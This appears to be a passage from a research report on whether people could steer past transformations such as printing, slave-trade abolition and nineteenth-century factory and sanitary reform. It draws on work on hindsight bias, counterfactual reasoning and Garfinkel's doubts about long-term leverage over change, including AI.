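Printing better fits the view that people had many chances to steer a transformation. In *We are an information revolution species*, Ada Palmer (2023) argues that printing arrived in stages. Gutenberg was producing bulky Bibles in 1450. Forty years later printers were selling pocket books, and after another two decades pamphlet writers and mounted news carriers had formed networks of their own. When Luther released his Ninety-Five Theses in Wittenberg in 1517, a printed version appeared in London only seventeen days later. People alive then could remember scribes spending six months on one book.

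Each wave gave authorities and printers new decisions to make. Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, thinks that how much harm new media do depends largely on such decisions, and that societies can learn to make them better. But each wave posed a different problem. A bishop who had learned to supervise a few workshops making expensive Bibles had learned little about how to stop a pamphlet that could cross Europe in under three weeks.

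Palmer also credits new information technologies with helping the Reformation, the Enlightenment and the suffragettes, and says that democratising expression always aids the democratisation of power. The "always" is hard to defend, because early presses also printed witch-hunting manuals and propaganda for both sides in the wars of religion.

### Whig history and inevitability

The British historian Herbert Butterfield criticised this sort of story in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The Whigs were the party that had championed Parliament against the Crown, and Whig historians described the English past as the steady growth of liberty. Butterfield objected that these historians sorted people into friends and enemies of progress according to how the present turned out, then credited the friends with results they had never sought.

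Religious liberty was his main example. Luther and his Catholic opponents each wanted the true faith to prevail, and neither side valued toleration much. Toleration emerged from the long conflict between them, partly because neither could win, so in this report's terms Luther changed the outcome without steering it. A historian who calls Luther a champion of religious freedom treats an unintended result as something Luther planned.

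Whig history can therefore make change look either harder or easier to steer than it was. It makes the present look like the natural outcome, which suggests that people had little choice. It also fills the past with reformers who saw what was needed and achieved it, which makes steering look easy.

In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Nils Gilman (2026) offers a way to avoid the mistake. He explains historical outcomes by three factors. Structure means the large, slow-changing conditions people act under, such as population trends and long-established institutions. Agency is what people and organisations choose to do. Contingency covers accidents and coincidences that nobody chose or could have foreseen. In the French Revolution, the monarchy's weak finances were structure, the king's decision to flee Paris was agency, and the terrible harvest of 1788 was contingency. Gilman thinks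 all three always contribute, and that historians should argue about how much each contributed.

He calls it "bad history" to present even the French Revolution as inevitable, because the outcome was deeply uncertain to people living at the time. He also complains that social theorists from Marx onwards have argued about structure and agency while treating contingency as noise. His cautionary example is modernisation theory, influential among American social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s. Its supporters identified the forces they believed had made the West modern and assumed the same forces would lead every other country to the same outcome.

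Gilman's warning is sound, but he doesn't quite follow it himself. He says history would turn out differently if we could run it again, which nobody can check, and elsewhere in the same essay he calls the deep forces of the present "inexorable". The framework also gives no way to weigh structure, agency and contingency against each other, so two historians can agree that all three mattered in 1789 and still disagree completely about whether anyone could have prevented the Terror.

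### What historians would make of "many chances to steer"

None of these historians was writing about the phrase, so we can only infer how they would react to it. Most would probably accept that long transformations were messy, that people argued over them at the time and that the results varied from place to place. They would probably be less happy with "steer", which suggests one vehicle and a driver who can see the road, and with "many", which implies that chances can be counted without first deciding which outcome they were chances to change.

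Historians who stress structure would say that the most important features of a transformation would usually have been the same under different decision-makers. England's rulers could not hold wages down once a third or more of the workers had died. Other Western countries, with different kings and parliaments, reached incomes comparable to Britain's fairly quickly, each by its own route. If such different choices led to such similar results, the choices cannot have mattered much to the outcome. On this view, people had chances mainly to affect the timing of a transformation and the distribution of its burdens, which can still matter a great deal to those who bear them.

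Defenders of contingency would answer that "similar places" can differ in most of what people cared about. Two countries can have the same income per head when one is a democracy and the other a dictatorship. The modernisation theorists also expected countries to end up alike, and they were wrong about much of the world. Timing can be decisive too. Gilman points out that Covid-19 appeared just as an American president was seeking re-election and the technology for mRNA vaccines had matured. No deep structure made these coincide, yet the combination had consequences that are still unfolding.

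The many-chances view, however, requires that people could have steered events, not only that events could have turned out differently. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ada Palmer on Viking Metaphysics, Contingent Moments, and Censorship* (2023), Palmer describes how Voltaire's father almost had him banished to South America when Voltaire was barely in his twenties. The Enlightenment might have looked quite different if he had. Palmer takes this as a reminder that every one of us shapes history, which may be true. But Voltaire's father was deciding what to do about a troublesome son. He could not have steered the Enlightenment, because he had no way of knowing it was at stake.

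Contingency can even weaken the case that people can steer change. If a father's bad temper can redirect the Enlightenment, something equally small can wreck a reformer's careful plan. People steer best when their actions can change a system and they can predict how it will respond.

### Experiments on hindsight

Psychologists have tested how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of it. In the classic experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students short passages about unfamiliar events. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. It mentioned the Gurkhas' small numbers and bravery, the harsh mountain climate and the British officers' early defeats. The students then used the passage to estimate how likely each of four endings had been.

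One group saw no ending. Each of the other four read an extra sentence stating that one of the endings had really happened, which for three of the groups was false. These were the average estimates from the English-speaking students, with twenty in each group:

| Ending | Estimate by students who saw no ending | Estimate by students who believed this ending had happened |
|---|---:|---:|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
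| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. They also reinterpreted the evidence. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78. Those who saw no ending rated it at 4.28, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

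Part of the rise in estimates could be reasonable, because somebody who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned that mountains matter more in war than the passage suggested. So Fischhoff asked another eighty students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They could not set the knowledge aside, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a further experiment, students guessed what others who had not seen an ending would say. Those who had seen one overestimated how well the others would predict it, by 8.7 points.

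He called the effect "creeping determinism" and suggested that historians suffer from it too. As evidence, he quoted R. H. Tawney, who, writing about the enclosures, accused historians of making the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

Hindsight made outcomes look likelier, but only 2.1% of the students who saw an ending said it had been certain. A historian with an archive is also in a very different position from a student who has read 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The historian knows more about the alternatives, but has also spent years assembling a story that leads to the known result. These experiments can't show which of those differences matters more.

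Attempts to replicate the 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of these attempts, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, appears from its title and wording to be an earlier report of the Brazilian study.

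The evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond this one design, and psychologists had published more than 800 papers on the bias by 2012. In one study that Fischhoff mentions, participants predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had taken place. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that the bias has appeared in many settings and that warning people about it does little to reduce it.

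Hindsight bias can hide chances people had to change events, by making the outcome look inevitable, but it can also create chances that nobody really had. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, observed that a warning signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but beforehand is mixed up with many others that point elsewhere. A reader who sees only the signals that turned out to matter will conclude that the Americans missed one opportunity after another to prepare. The same bias can lead someone to think both that a disaster was bound to happen and that any competent official would have prevented it.

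### Experiments on imagined alternatives

Thinking hard about what else could have happened is an obvious remedy, but it has its own bias. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory of politics and liked settled explanations were more likely than others to reject "close-call" counterfactuals, claims that a small change would have led to a very different result. Experts can evidently defend a theory by denying that the past could easily have contradicted it.

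Tetlock and Lebow then ran experiments, including one on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Experts judged how likely a peaceful ending had been at successive points in the crisis, and separately how likely a more violent ending had been. One or the other had to happen, so the two figures should add up to 100% at each point. Some experts also had to divide the violent endings into more specific ones, for instance by whether fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, and whether it was conventional or nuclear. After imagining the violent endings in this detail, they judged them more probable, and the two figures could add up to more than 100%.

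To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, an expert might think peace was 75% likely and violence 25% likely. Asked about particular kinds of violence, the same expert gives 15% to a limited clash at sea, 15% to an invasion of Cuba and 10% to a wider war. Each figure seems modest, but they add up to 40%, which brings the total with peace to 115%. At least one estimate must be wrong, but the total doesn't show which. The expert may have overrated the vivid alternatives or underrated violence at the start.

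Tetlock and Lebow warned that experts who put more effort into imagining other worlds risk giving too much probability to too many of them. They also saw benefits in the exercise, because many experts surprised themselves when they followed a what-if through. Richard Ned Lebow (2009) still defends counterfactuals as a way to expose assumptions so familiar that nobody notices them. That seems a good reason to use counterfactuals, but it isn't a reason to believe the probabilities experts assign to them.

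### How the question shapes the answer

A historian could use the same archive to make Britain's industrialisation look either certain or fragile, depending on the question. Asking why it happened leads to a list of causes, such as coal, wages, farming and the navy, and industrialisation looks more certain with each one added. Few people answering that question will spend as long on why it might have failed. A historian who asks where things could have gone differently will look for narrow escapes instead, such as a war nearly lost or an inventor who almost went bankrupt, and these make the result look more fragile.

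The answer also depends on how exactly the question describes the outcome. Suppose five workshops are independently trying to build a better engine, and each has a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

A historian can fairly say that somebody was close to certain to build the engine, even if any particular workshop had only about an even chance of success. Almost any event looks improbable if it is described in enough detail. If an outcome needed ten independent steps to go exactly as they did, and each was 90% likely, the whole sequence had only about a 35% chance.

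"It was inevitable" and "there were many chances" can therefore both be true of the same transformation, if the first refers to the engine and the second to the workshop. Reformers usually care about a question in between, which neither claim does much to answer. For example, they might accept that mills were coming but still want to know whether children had to work in them.

A fairer procedure starts by specifying the outcome and the date. The historian then estimates how likely the outcome was on that date and, separately, how likely its alternatives were, and revises both estimates until they add up to 100%. Letters, votes and forecasts from before the outcome help, because the people who produced them could not know the ending. But hindsight usually affects which of them reach a history book. Corfield mentions an English writer who in 1690 predicted a revolution in France, almost a hundred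 years before it happened. If the French monarchy had survived, historians would probably not have cited the prediction.

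## Case history: the abolition of British slavery, 1783 to 1838

The campaign against British slavery is probably the best case for the view that well-intentioned people get many chances to steer transformative change. A fairly small group repeatedly asked Parliament for a specific change over two decades, lost nearly every time and then won. Their success has lasted, and it remade society in Britain's Caribbean colonies, where most people were enslaved. Until 1807 the abolitionists mainly attacked the slave trade, in which ships carried captives from Africa to the Americas. From 1823 they attacked slavery itself.

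The table lists the main House of Commons votes on the slave trade. Most of the figures come from the historian Stephen Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021). The figures for 27 April 1792 come from McCarthy's *Historians, Activists and Britain's Slave Trade Abolition Debate* (2022), and those for 1807 come from UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
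|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| April 1791 | End the trade | 88 | 163 | Defeated |
| 2–3 April 1792 | End it gradually | 230 | 85 | Agreed in principle |
| 27 April 1792 | End it on 1 January 1796 | 151 | 132 | Passed, but stalled in the Lords |
| 1794 | Stop supplying foreign colonies | 56 | 38 | Passed, but failed in the Lords |
| February 1795 | Carry out the 1792 decision | 61 | 78 | Postponed |
| March 1796 | End the trade | 70 | 74 | Defeated |
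| February 1805 | End the trade | 70 | 77 | Defeated |
| 1807 | End the trade | 283 | 16 | Became law |

### From the first petition to the vote of 1792

Many people in Britain disapproved of slavery long before anyone organised against it. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, by the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, stresses how wide the gap can be between moral opinion and action. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, the British blamed American planters, and very little changed. But the quarrel divided Britain's political elite, and Brown argues that this made slavery a political issue. If he is right, the abolitionists got their first opening from the American War of Independence, which was fought over other issues.

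Some Quakers, members of a Protestant group opposed to violence, had owned slaves until purists among them made giving up slaves a test of being a proper Quaker. In 1783 the Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade, and Parliament quickly dismissed it. Four years later, nine Quakers and three others founded a society in London to campaign through pamphlets, lectures and petitions. In 1788 about 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed a single petition.

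Parliament's first concession was Dolben's Act of 1788, which kept the slave trade legal but made it slightly less cruel by limiting how many captives a ship could carry for its size. The Brookes, which abolitionists made famous with a diagram of its packed hold, had carried 609 people on one earlier voyage, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. Under the Act it could carry far fewer.

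William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, introduced his first motion to abolish the slave trade in 1791 and lost by almost two to one. About 55 MPs had West Indian connections, and only about 30 were committed abolitionists. Campaigners then collected more than 500 petitions, and Wilberforce tried again in April 1792. The home secretary, Henry Dundas, proposed adding the word "gradually", and the amended motion passed easily, with 230 votes in favour according to the parliamentary record. Dundas wanted the trade to end in 1800, but MPs chose 1796.

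Within five years of the society's foundation, the Commons had voted to end the trade on a fixed date. The House of Lords then voted by 63 to 36 to hear its own evidence. Peers listened to witnesses for six days, continued the matter into the next session and abandoned it in 1794.

### War, revolution and a defeat by four votes

By then two events had made abolition much harder. In August 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolt that eventually created Haiti. In February 1793 revolutionary France declared war on Britain. Opponents could present abolition as a French idea that would start revolts in Britain's Caribbean colonies, and mass petitions began to look like sedition.

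The revolt also crippled Europe's largest supplier of sugar. According to a study that Animal Charity Evaluators has since retired, the real price of sugar was nearly 30% higher by 1795 than before the revolt, which gave British planters good reason to buy more captives. The government gained its own stake in the trade when it decided to use enslaved soldiers to defend the islands. Between 1795 and 1808 it bought about 13,400 people for its West India regiments, more than any other single buyer.

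Wilberforce came closest in March 1796, when he lost by four votes while ten or twelve of his usual supporters were in the country or at the opera. Their votes probably wouldn't have ended the slave trade eleven years earlier, because the Lords had blocked the 1792 measure and the narrower bill of 1794, and nothing suggests that peers had softened since. The Commons had 558 members, according to Understanding Slavery, so about three-quarters of them didn't vote, and a better-attended division could have gone either way. Dundas, now secretary for war, spoke against the bill, and at least a dozen MPs allied with him voted against it.

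Historians still argue about whether Dundas's amendment ruined a real chance of abolition in 1792. Mullen calls Dundas a "great delayer" because his plan depended on the consent of colonial assemblies that planters controlled, and because he later worked with the planters' lobby. McCarthy replies that the king's family, the Lords, the merchants and the war would have delayed abolition without him. Mullen largely agrees that the Lords stopped the measure in 1792. He also quotes Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, who believed that without the "fatal word gradual" the planters' friends would have won in the Commons. Fuller had no reason to flatter Dundas, and his view makes it hard to see the amendment as the lost opportunity.

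The abolitionists may have missed a chance a year earlier. Beilby Porteus, the Bishop of London and an ally of Wilberforce, thought they should have asked for gradual abolition from the start, and some later historians have suggested that a better parliamentary manager could have won by 1793. Denmark chose gradual abolition. In early 1792 its king approved a ban that would begin in 1803, and the man who designed it blamed the British campaigners' troubles on their demand for immediate abolition. But Danish traders carried more captives than ever during the ten-year delay. The Danish king could also act by edict, while Wilberforce needed the approval of both houses of Parliament.

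The planters' side learned from its defeats too. In 1797 Charles Ellis, who owned an estate in Jamaica, persuaded the Commons to ask the colonial assemblies to improve conditions for enslaved people, supposedly to make the slave trade unnecessary. A private planning document shows that the planters' lobby meant the policy partly to block Wilberforce. By 1804 only Barbados had attempted even token legislation. Wilberforce's motions in 1797, 1798, 1799 and 1802 all failed.

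### How the Act of 1807 passed

In 1804 an abolition bill passed the Commons, but the cabinet agreed to postpone the matter until the following year, when MPs defeated abolition by seven votes. Two years later an enormous majority voted for it. So many MPs are unlikely to have changed their moral views in two years, but several other things had changed.

The prime minister, William Pitt, had supported abolition but led a divided cabinet. He died in January 1806, and Lord Grenville formed a government that was willing to act. Union with Ireland had added a hundred MPs in 1801, few of them with West Indian interests. Sugar had also become less profitable. British planters doubled their output during the 1790s, rival colonies also expanded, and prices fell. By 1799 creditors had forced the sale of 100 of Jamaica's 830 sugar estates and begun proceedings against another 115. Just before abolition,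 planters used their pamphlets mainly to ask for government aid and wrote little about the slave trade.

The abolitionists also changed their tactics. In 1806 they backed a bill to stop British traders supplying foreign colonies, and played down how much of the trade it would end. A similar bill had failed in 1794, but after more than a decade of war it was awkward to defend selling labour to the enemy. Opponents grasped the bill's full effect by the third reading, too late to stop it. Grenville then introduced the main bill in the Lords, where earlier attempts had stalled, and peers supported it by 100 to 34. The king gave his assent on 25 March 1807.

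Even the failed resolution of 1792 later gave abolitionists an argument. In an 1806 speech reprinted in African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011), an MP, apparently Charles James Fox, reminded the Commons that it had resolved to end the trade by 1796 and that "no one step" had followed, and argued that it had to act to protect its reputation.

### The people carried during the delay

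Mullen used the SlaveVoyages database to count the people British ships carried from Africa after the 1792 vote. From 1793 until the trade ended, they carried more than 583,000 people in over two thousand voyages, nearly a fifth of all the captives British ships ever carried. The true figure is somewhat higher, because this total leaves out the last eight months of 1792.

The whole total measures the cost of delay only if immediate abolition was possible. SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* gives 283,959 people for British ships from 1801 to 1825, nearly all of them before 1808. That leaves about 299,000 for the eight years from 1793 to 1800, or roughly 37,000 a year. If the yearly numbers were fairly even, they allow a rough estimate for each date that politicians discussed in 1792:

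| If the British trade had ended | People British ships carried afterwards |
|---|---:|
| at the start of 1793 | about 583,000 |
| at the start of 1796, as the Commons voted | about 470,000 |
| at the start of 1800, as Dundas proposed | about 320,000 |

So even Dundas's slow timetable would have kept about 320,000 people off British ships if Parliament had enforced it. More than one captive in eight died on the crossing, based on Royal Museums Greenwich's figures for the whole British trade.

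Other countries' ships would have carried some of these people. Dundas used this as an argument for delay, and later events partly support him. Ships of all countries took about 2.01 million people from Africa between 1776 and 1800 and 1.88 million between 1801 and 1825, a fall of only 7% in the period when Britain left the trade. Ships under Portuguese and Brazilian flags took 1.16 million in the second period, up from 0.67 million. The transatlantic trade became small only after 1850, following decades of British diplomatic and naval pressure.

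### Emancipation and the revolt in Jamaica

The abolitionists had expected slavery to decline slowly without new captives. They reasoned that planters would have to treat enslaved people better, and that one improvement would lead to another. According to Brown, this didn't happen. Campaigners first suspected smuggling and asked for a register of enslaved people. They then tried to make slavery milder. When the planters would not cooperate, the campaigners demanded gradual and finally immediate emancipation. An organised campaign against slavery itself began sixteen years after the Act of 1807.

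Enslaved people resisted without waiting for that campaign, and before 1807 their resistance probably had mixed effects on Parliament. The revolt in Saint-Domingue frightened MPs away from abolition, but it also led planters elsewhere to overproduce, which weakened the planters' lobby a decade later. In Britain, the formerly enslaved writers Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano helped turn opinion against the trade. Later revolts helped the cause more directly. One in Demerara, now part of Guyana, won sympathy for emancipation in the 1820s, and the largest broke out in Jamaica just after Christmas 1831.

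Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned a strike in which people would refuse to return to work without wages. It became an uprising of up to 60,000 people, about a fifth of Jamaica's enslaved population. Troops and militia crushed it within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people, including Sharpe. White colonists also wrecked missionaries' chapels, which outraged churchgoers in Britain.

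The revolt showed MPs that keeping slavery would require repeated force. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the 1832 Reform Act, which followed within months and gave seats to industrial towns. Sharpe and his followers fit the definition of well-intentioned actors at least as well as Wilberforce does, but they had far less freedom to act. According to Brown, the British abolitionists took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves.

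In 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions for abolition, and Parliament passed an Act to end slavery in most of the empire. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 5% of national income. It paid nothing to the freed people, who had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", mostly without wages. After more protest, Parliament and the colonies ended apprenticeship early, in 1838. Planters then brought in workers from India on contracts that bound them for years, and workers who left could be imprisoned. Britain allowed this indentured labour until the early twentieth century.

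Abolition therefore changed the outcome, and the change lasted, but whether it matched the intention depends on whose intention is meant. Nearly all the abolitionists had expected freed people to keep working on the plantations, and most did not think of them as equals. The result was closer to these expectations than to Sharpe's demand for immediate wages and freedom.

### Disputed causes

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, which then outgrew the colonies. As the West Indies became less important, businessmen resented paying high prices to protect the planters' sugar, and the planters lost their allies. On his account, humanitarians won mainly because abolition would by then do Britain little economic harm.

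Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had ended a flourishing trade at real cost to itself. In 1805 its colonies still produced more than half of the world's sugar. He attributed abolition to mass mobilisation. Most historians now accept that the long decline of the West Indian economy began after abolition, which is a serious problem for Williams's timing. But a weaker version of his argument has survived. David Beck Ryden points to the slump in sugar just before 1807, which may help explain why the Lords gave way that year. Santin (2014) likewise found that the law passed once abolitionist MPs made more economic arguments in their speeches, though the speeches may have reflected the slump without changing any votes.

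Brown instead asks why the movement began in the 1780s and not earlier. He argues that after Britain lost its American colonies, opposing slavery became a way for the empire, a church or an ambitious young man to gain moral standing. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important English campaigner, was in his early twenties and hoped to make his name. Brown doesn't think such motives made people insincere. But if people joined partly for moral standing, a shift in what earned it could open or close a chance regardless of the sugar price.

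Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, try to combine economic interests and values, and to measure them. In their model, a group joins the campaign if

v > s + c/Δ,

where v is the strength of its objection to slavery, s is the income it gets from slavery, c is the cost of campaigning and Δ is how much its support raises the chance of success. The cost falls as more people join. Take a group with v = 5, s = 1, c = 1 and Δ = 0.2 (all invented). The right-hand side is 6, so the group stays out. If others have already joined and the cost falls to 0.6, the right-hand side is 4 and the group joins too. Industrialisation made manufacturers richer and so raised their Δ, and once they joined, campaigning became cheaper for everyone else.

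To test this, Figueroa and Fouka matched about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions to some 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of local industry exists for the period, so they used two substitutes. One combined local coal deposits with national coal consumption, and the other medieval water mills with national industrial output. Over the period, petitions grew about 19% more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none. The equivalent figure for water mills was 21%. Industrial parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and Catholic rights, but not more against abolition, so they were not petitioning more about everything.

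Medieval mills might have stood in places that were unusual in other ways. Figueroa and Fouka therefore repeated the analysis using only the variation in mill locations that river flow and slope could predict. The estimated effect became more than ten times larger. They offer plausible reasons, including that places with good water power made the most of their mills, but such a large increase leaves the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

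Among 546 MPs from the reformed Parliament of 1832–33, industrialists were 36 percentage points more likely than other MPs to vote at least once with the anti-slavery side, or 27 points after allowing for party, religion, constituency and other differences. Slave owners were about 20 points less likely to do so. Only 7% of MPs with noble titles had links to slave ownership, compared with 30% of merchants, yet the nobles were if anything less supportive of abolition, which financial interest alone does not explain.

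This is good evidence of who supported abolition by the 1830s, but weaker evidence of who supported it in 1807. The parish data skip from 1792 to 1814, and the votes come from a Parliament with many more industrial seats than the one in 1807. A surviving Manchester petition from 1806 partly fills the gap. Counting only signatories whose jobs are known, about 8% of the town's manufacturers signed, compared with 0.5% of its textile workers, and the manufacturers tended to sign earlier. But manufacturers had hardly any votes in the House of Lords, which had been the main obstacle.

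### Whether the chances were independent

Most of Wilberforce's many motions faced the same obstacles, so counting each as a separate chance would overstate how many there were. From 1793 to 1804 the war, the fear of revolt and the hostility of the Lords lasted from one session to the next, so after a defeat in 1797, another in 1798 was very likely. A fairer count would be about three chances, in 1791–92, 1804–07 and 1830–33. Events outside the abolitionists' control helped to create each of them.

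Persistence still mattered, because each campaign left behind local committees, evidence and MPs who had committed themselves. In 1806 the abolitionists used the failed resolution of 1792 as an argument. When Grenville took office, they had a bill, a majority within reach and nearly twenty years of campaigning experience. Without these, the opportunity of 1806 might have gone unused, as many others presumably have.

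It is less clear whether abolition would have come anyway. Industrialisation was going to strengthen the manufacturers with or without Clarkson, and Denmark had already banned its own slave trade. But Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and says that no country abolished it without British example or force. Haiti is an exception, since its people freed themselves. Brown's more cautious point, that industrial economies had no inherent need to abolish slavery, is harder to dismiss.

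Most of the good the campaign did may have come from bringing abolition forward. If the British trade had otherwise continued at the yearly rate of the 1790s until the end of 1832, when elections for the first reformed Parliament were under way, British ships would have carried more than 900,000 additional people. Some of those people were transported anyway under other flags.

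## Case history: reform in industrial Britain

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) imagines an Englishman in 1780 who knows that industry is coming and wants it to go well. Garfinkel doubts that this man could have done much that would have a lasting and foreseeable effect on the world today.

Garfinkel was answering people who wanted to work on AI because it might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In his view, a period can be enormously important and still offer little leverage. People have leverage only when an outcome could go either way, the result will last, and they can recognise in advance whether its effects will be good or bad. He accepts that such transitions are slow, and argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) that technologies such as electricity usually transform societies very gradually, but he doesn't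 infer from this that people can steer the change.

In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel considers what someone in 1750 might have tried, such as helping a country they admired to industrialise first or spreading inventions faster. Britain did industrialise first, but its dominance had largely faded two centuries later. Garfinkel also suggests that the move to farming brought more hierarchy, slavery and disease, and that people probably didn't notice because the change took so long.

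He also doubts that many decisions lock in for centuries. His clearest examples of lock-in are the major religions, and he accepts that the separation of powers in the American constitution has survived much as its designers intended. But he finds very few cases in which people could have predicted which choice would turn out well.

This is a demanding test. The same Englishman could have supported the Quakers' petition against the slave trade three years later. Most people who tried to improve industrial Britain wanted shorter hours for children already in the mills, and weren't thinking about the twenty-first century.

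### The Factory Acts

Many early cotton mills stood beside rivers in thinly populated places, and their owners brought in children from workhouses. These apprentices received food and lodging but no wages. In 1802 Parliament limited their working day to twelve hours and told local magistrates to appoint visitors to inspect the mills. Innes reports in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first and then stopped, and that the visitors rarely reported anything. Mill owners were supposed to register with the magistrates, but fewer and fewer did. Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the Act and whose son later became prime minister, was one of the few who continued to register.

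An Act of 1819 banned children under nine from cotton mills and set a twelve-hour limit for older ones, again without inspectors. Another in 1831 extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under 18, also without any means of enforcement. After three decades, reformers had persuaded Parliament to legislate several times but had changed little in the mills. According to Innes, the 1802 Act was still important because later campaigners could say that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions and only had to decide how much to regulate them and how.

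The Act of 1833 covered woollen mills as well as cotton. It limited children aged 9 to 13 to 48 hours a week and required two hours of schooling a day, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. It also created four paid inspectors, who had to report every year and could punish offenders. The *Factories Act 1833* let an inspector imprison someone for two months for refusing to pay a penalty.

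Four inspectors could not police 4,000 mills. At five visits a week, each would have needed nearly four years to see his thousand or so mills once. Many employers evaded the law. But the government now had officials whose job was to find out whether the law worked, and who could tell ministers why it didn't. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) quotes the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who called the appointment of inspectors "a step of immense, if unforeseen, consequences". Another historian, Henry Parris, found that inspectors took a leading part in later legislation, including laws that extended their own powers. If MacDonagh is right that nobody foresaw this, the 1833 Act's most useful provision was partly an accident.

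In 1844 Parliament required owners to fence off dangerous machinery and gave women the same twelve-hour limit as teenagers. Children could now start at eight, a year younger than before, but they became "half-timers", who worked six and a half hours a day and spent three at school. Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in the Commons, also moved an amendment for a ten-hour day. *Factory reform legislation of 1840s* (2008) recounts that it passed with the support of 95 Conservatives, but that the younger Peel then threatened to resign and made them reverse their vote. Two years later a ten-hours bill failed by ten votes, according to Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*. In 1847, with the Whigs in office, a ten-hours bill passed easily.

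Even then, employers found a way round it. Mills could legally run for fifteen hours a day, so an owner could scatter a worker's ten hours across that period, and an inspector would find them almost impossible to count. Parliament needed further Acts to define the working day. It didn't extend the rules to all factories with 50 or more workers until 1867, as UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* explains.

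It is less certain that these laws took children out of the mills. By the inspectors' figures, the number of children under 13 in textile mills fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838, but *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) disputes that the laws worked so quickly. It checks age certificates and school registers from two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, against the 1851 census, which had failed to record about a third of the children as mill workers. Correcting for this in cotton alone, it estimates that textile mills still employed 58,000 children under 13 in 1851. At the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9% in 1838 to 22.0% in 1841, then fell to 11.5% in 1844. The number of children there then held steady until about 1860, and most of the decline came later.

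You and Tertzakian compare a corrected figure for 1851 with an uncorrected one for 1835, so there may have been some decline after all. The industry was also growing, so a steady number of children would have been a shrinking share of its workers. Large firms could also afford to run schools for their half-timers, but small ones often could not. Still, a sudden collapse in child labour after 1833 now looks unlikely.

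The Acts did change the working day of the children who stayed. A half-timer at Quarry Bank in 1851 worked about half as long as the law had allowed a child to work in 1819, and also went to school. This was close to what Parliament intended in 1844, though achieving it took more than forty years of legislation.

### Water and sewers

Reformers had even more trouble with the towns. Manchester grew from about 75,000 people in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871, and Liverpool from 82,000 to 493,000, mostly without adequate drains or clean water. The Public Health Act of 1848 allowed towns to set up boards of health that could build drains and supply clean water. A central board could impose one on a town where more than 23 people in every thousand died each year, but elsewhere the decision lay largely with ratepayers, who would have to pay for the work.

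These figures for life expectancy at birth, in years, come from Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*:

| Place | 1811–20 | 1861–70 |
|---|---:|---:|
| London | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Large towns | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Small towns | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Rural areas | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| England and Wales | 41.1 | 41.2 |

Every kind of place became healthier, but the country as a whole hardly did, because so many people had moved from the healthier places to the deadlier ones. Large towns gained only half a year in five decades. By the 1860s, a baby born in one could expect to live 13.5 years less than a baby born in the countryside, and that gap had grown. (Two dates can't show whether the towns got worse in between and then partly recovered.)

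The Public Health Act of 1875 turned many of towns' optional powers into duties. *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* reports that health in English cities improved in the last third of the century, while public spending on water and sanitation rose substantially. People were also eating better by then, and Chapman (2018), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900*, points out that the effects of the two are hard to separate. Gallardo-Albarrán surveyed studies from around the world and found that infant mortality fell by roughly 10% to 30% after waterworks and sewers were built. They therefore probably saved many lives in English cities, but are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

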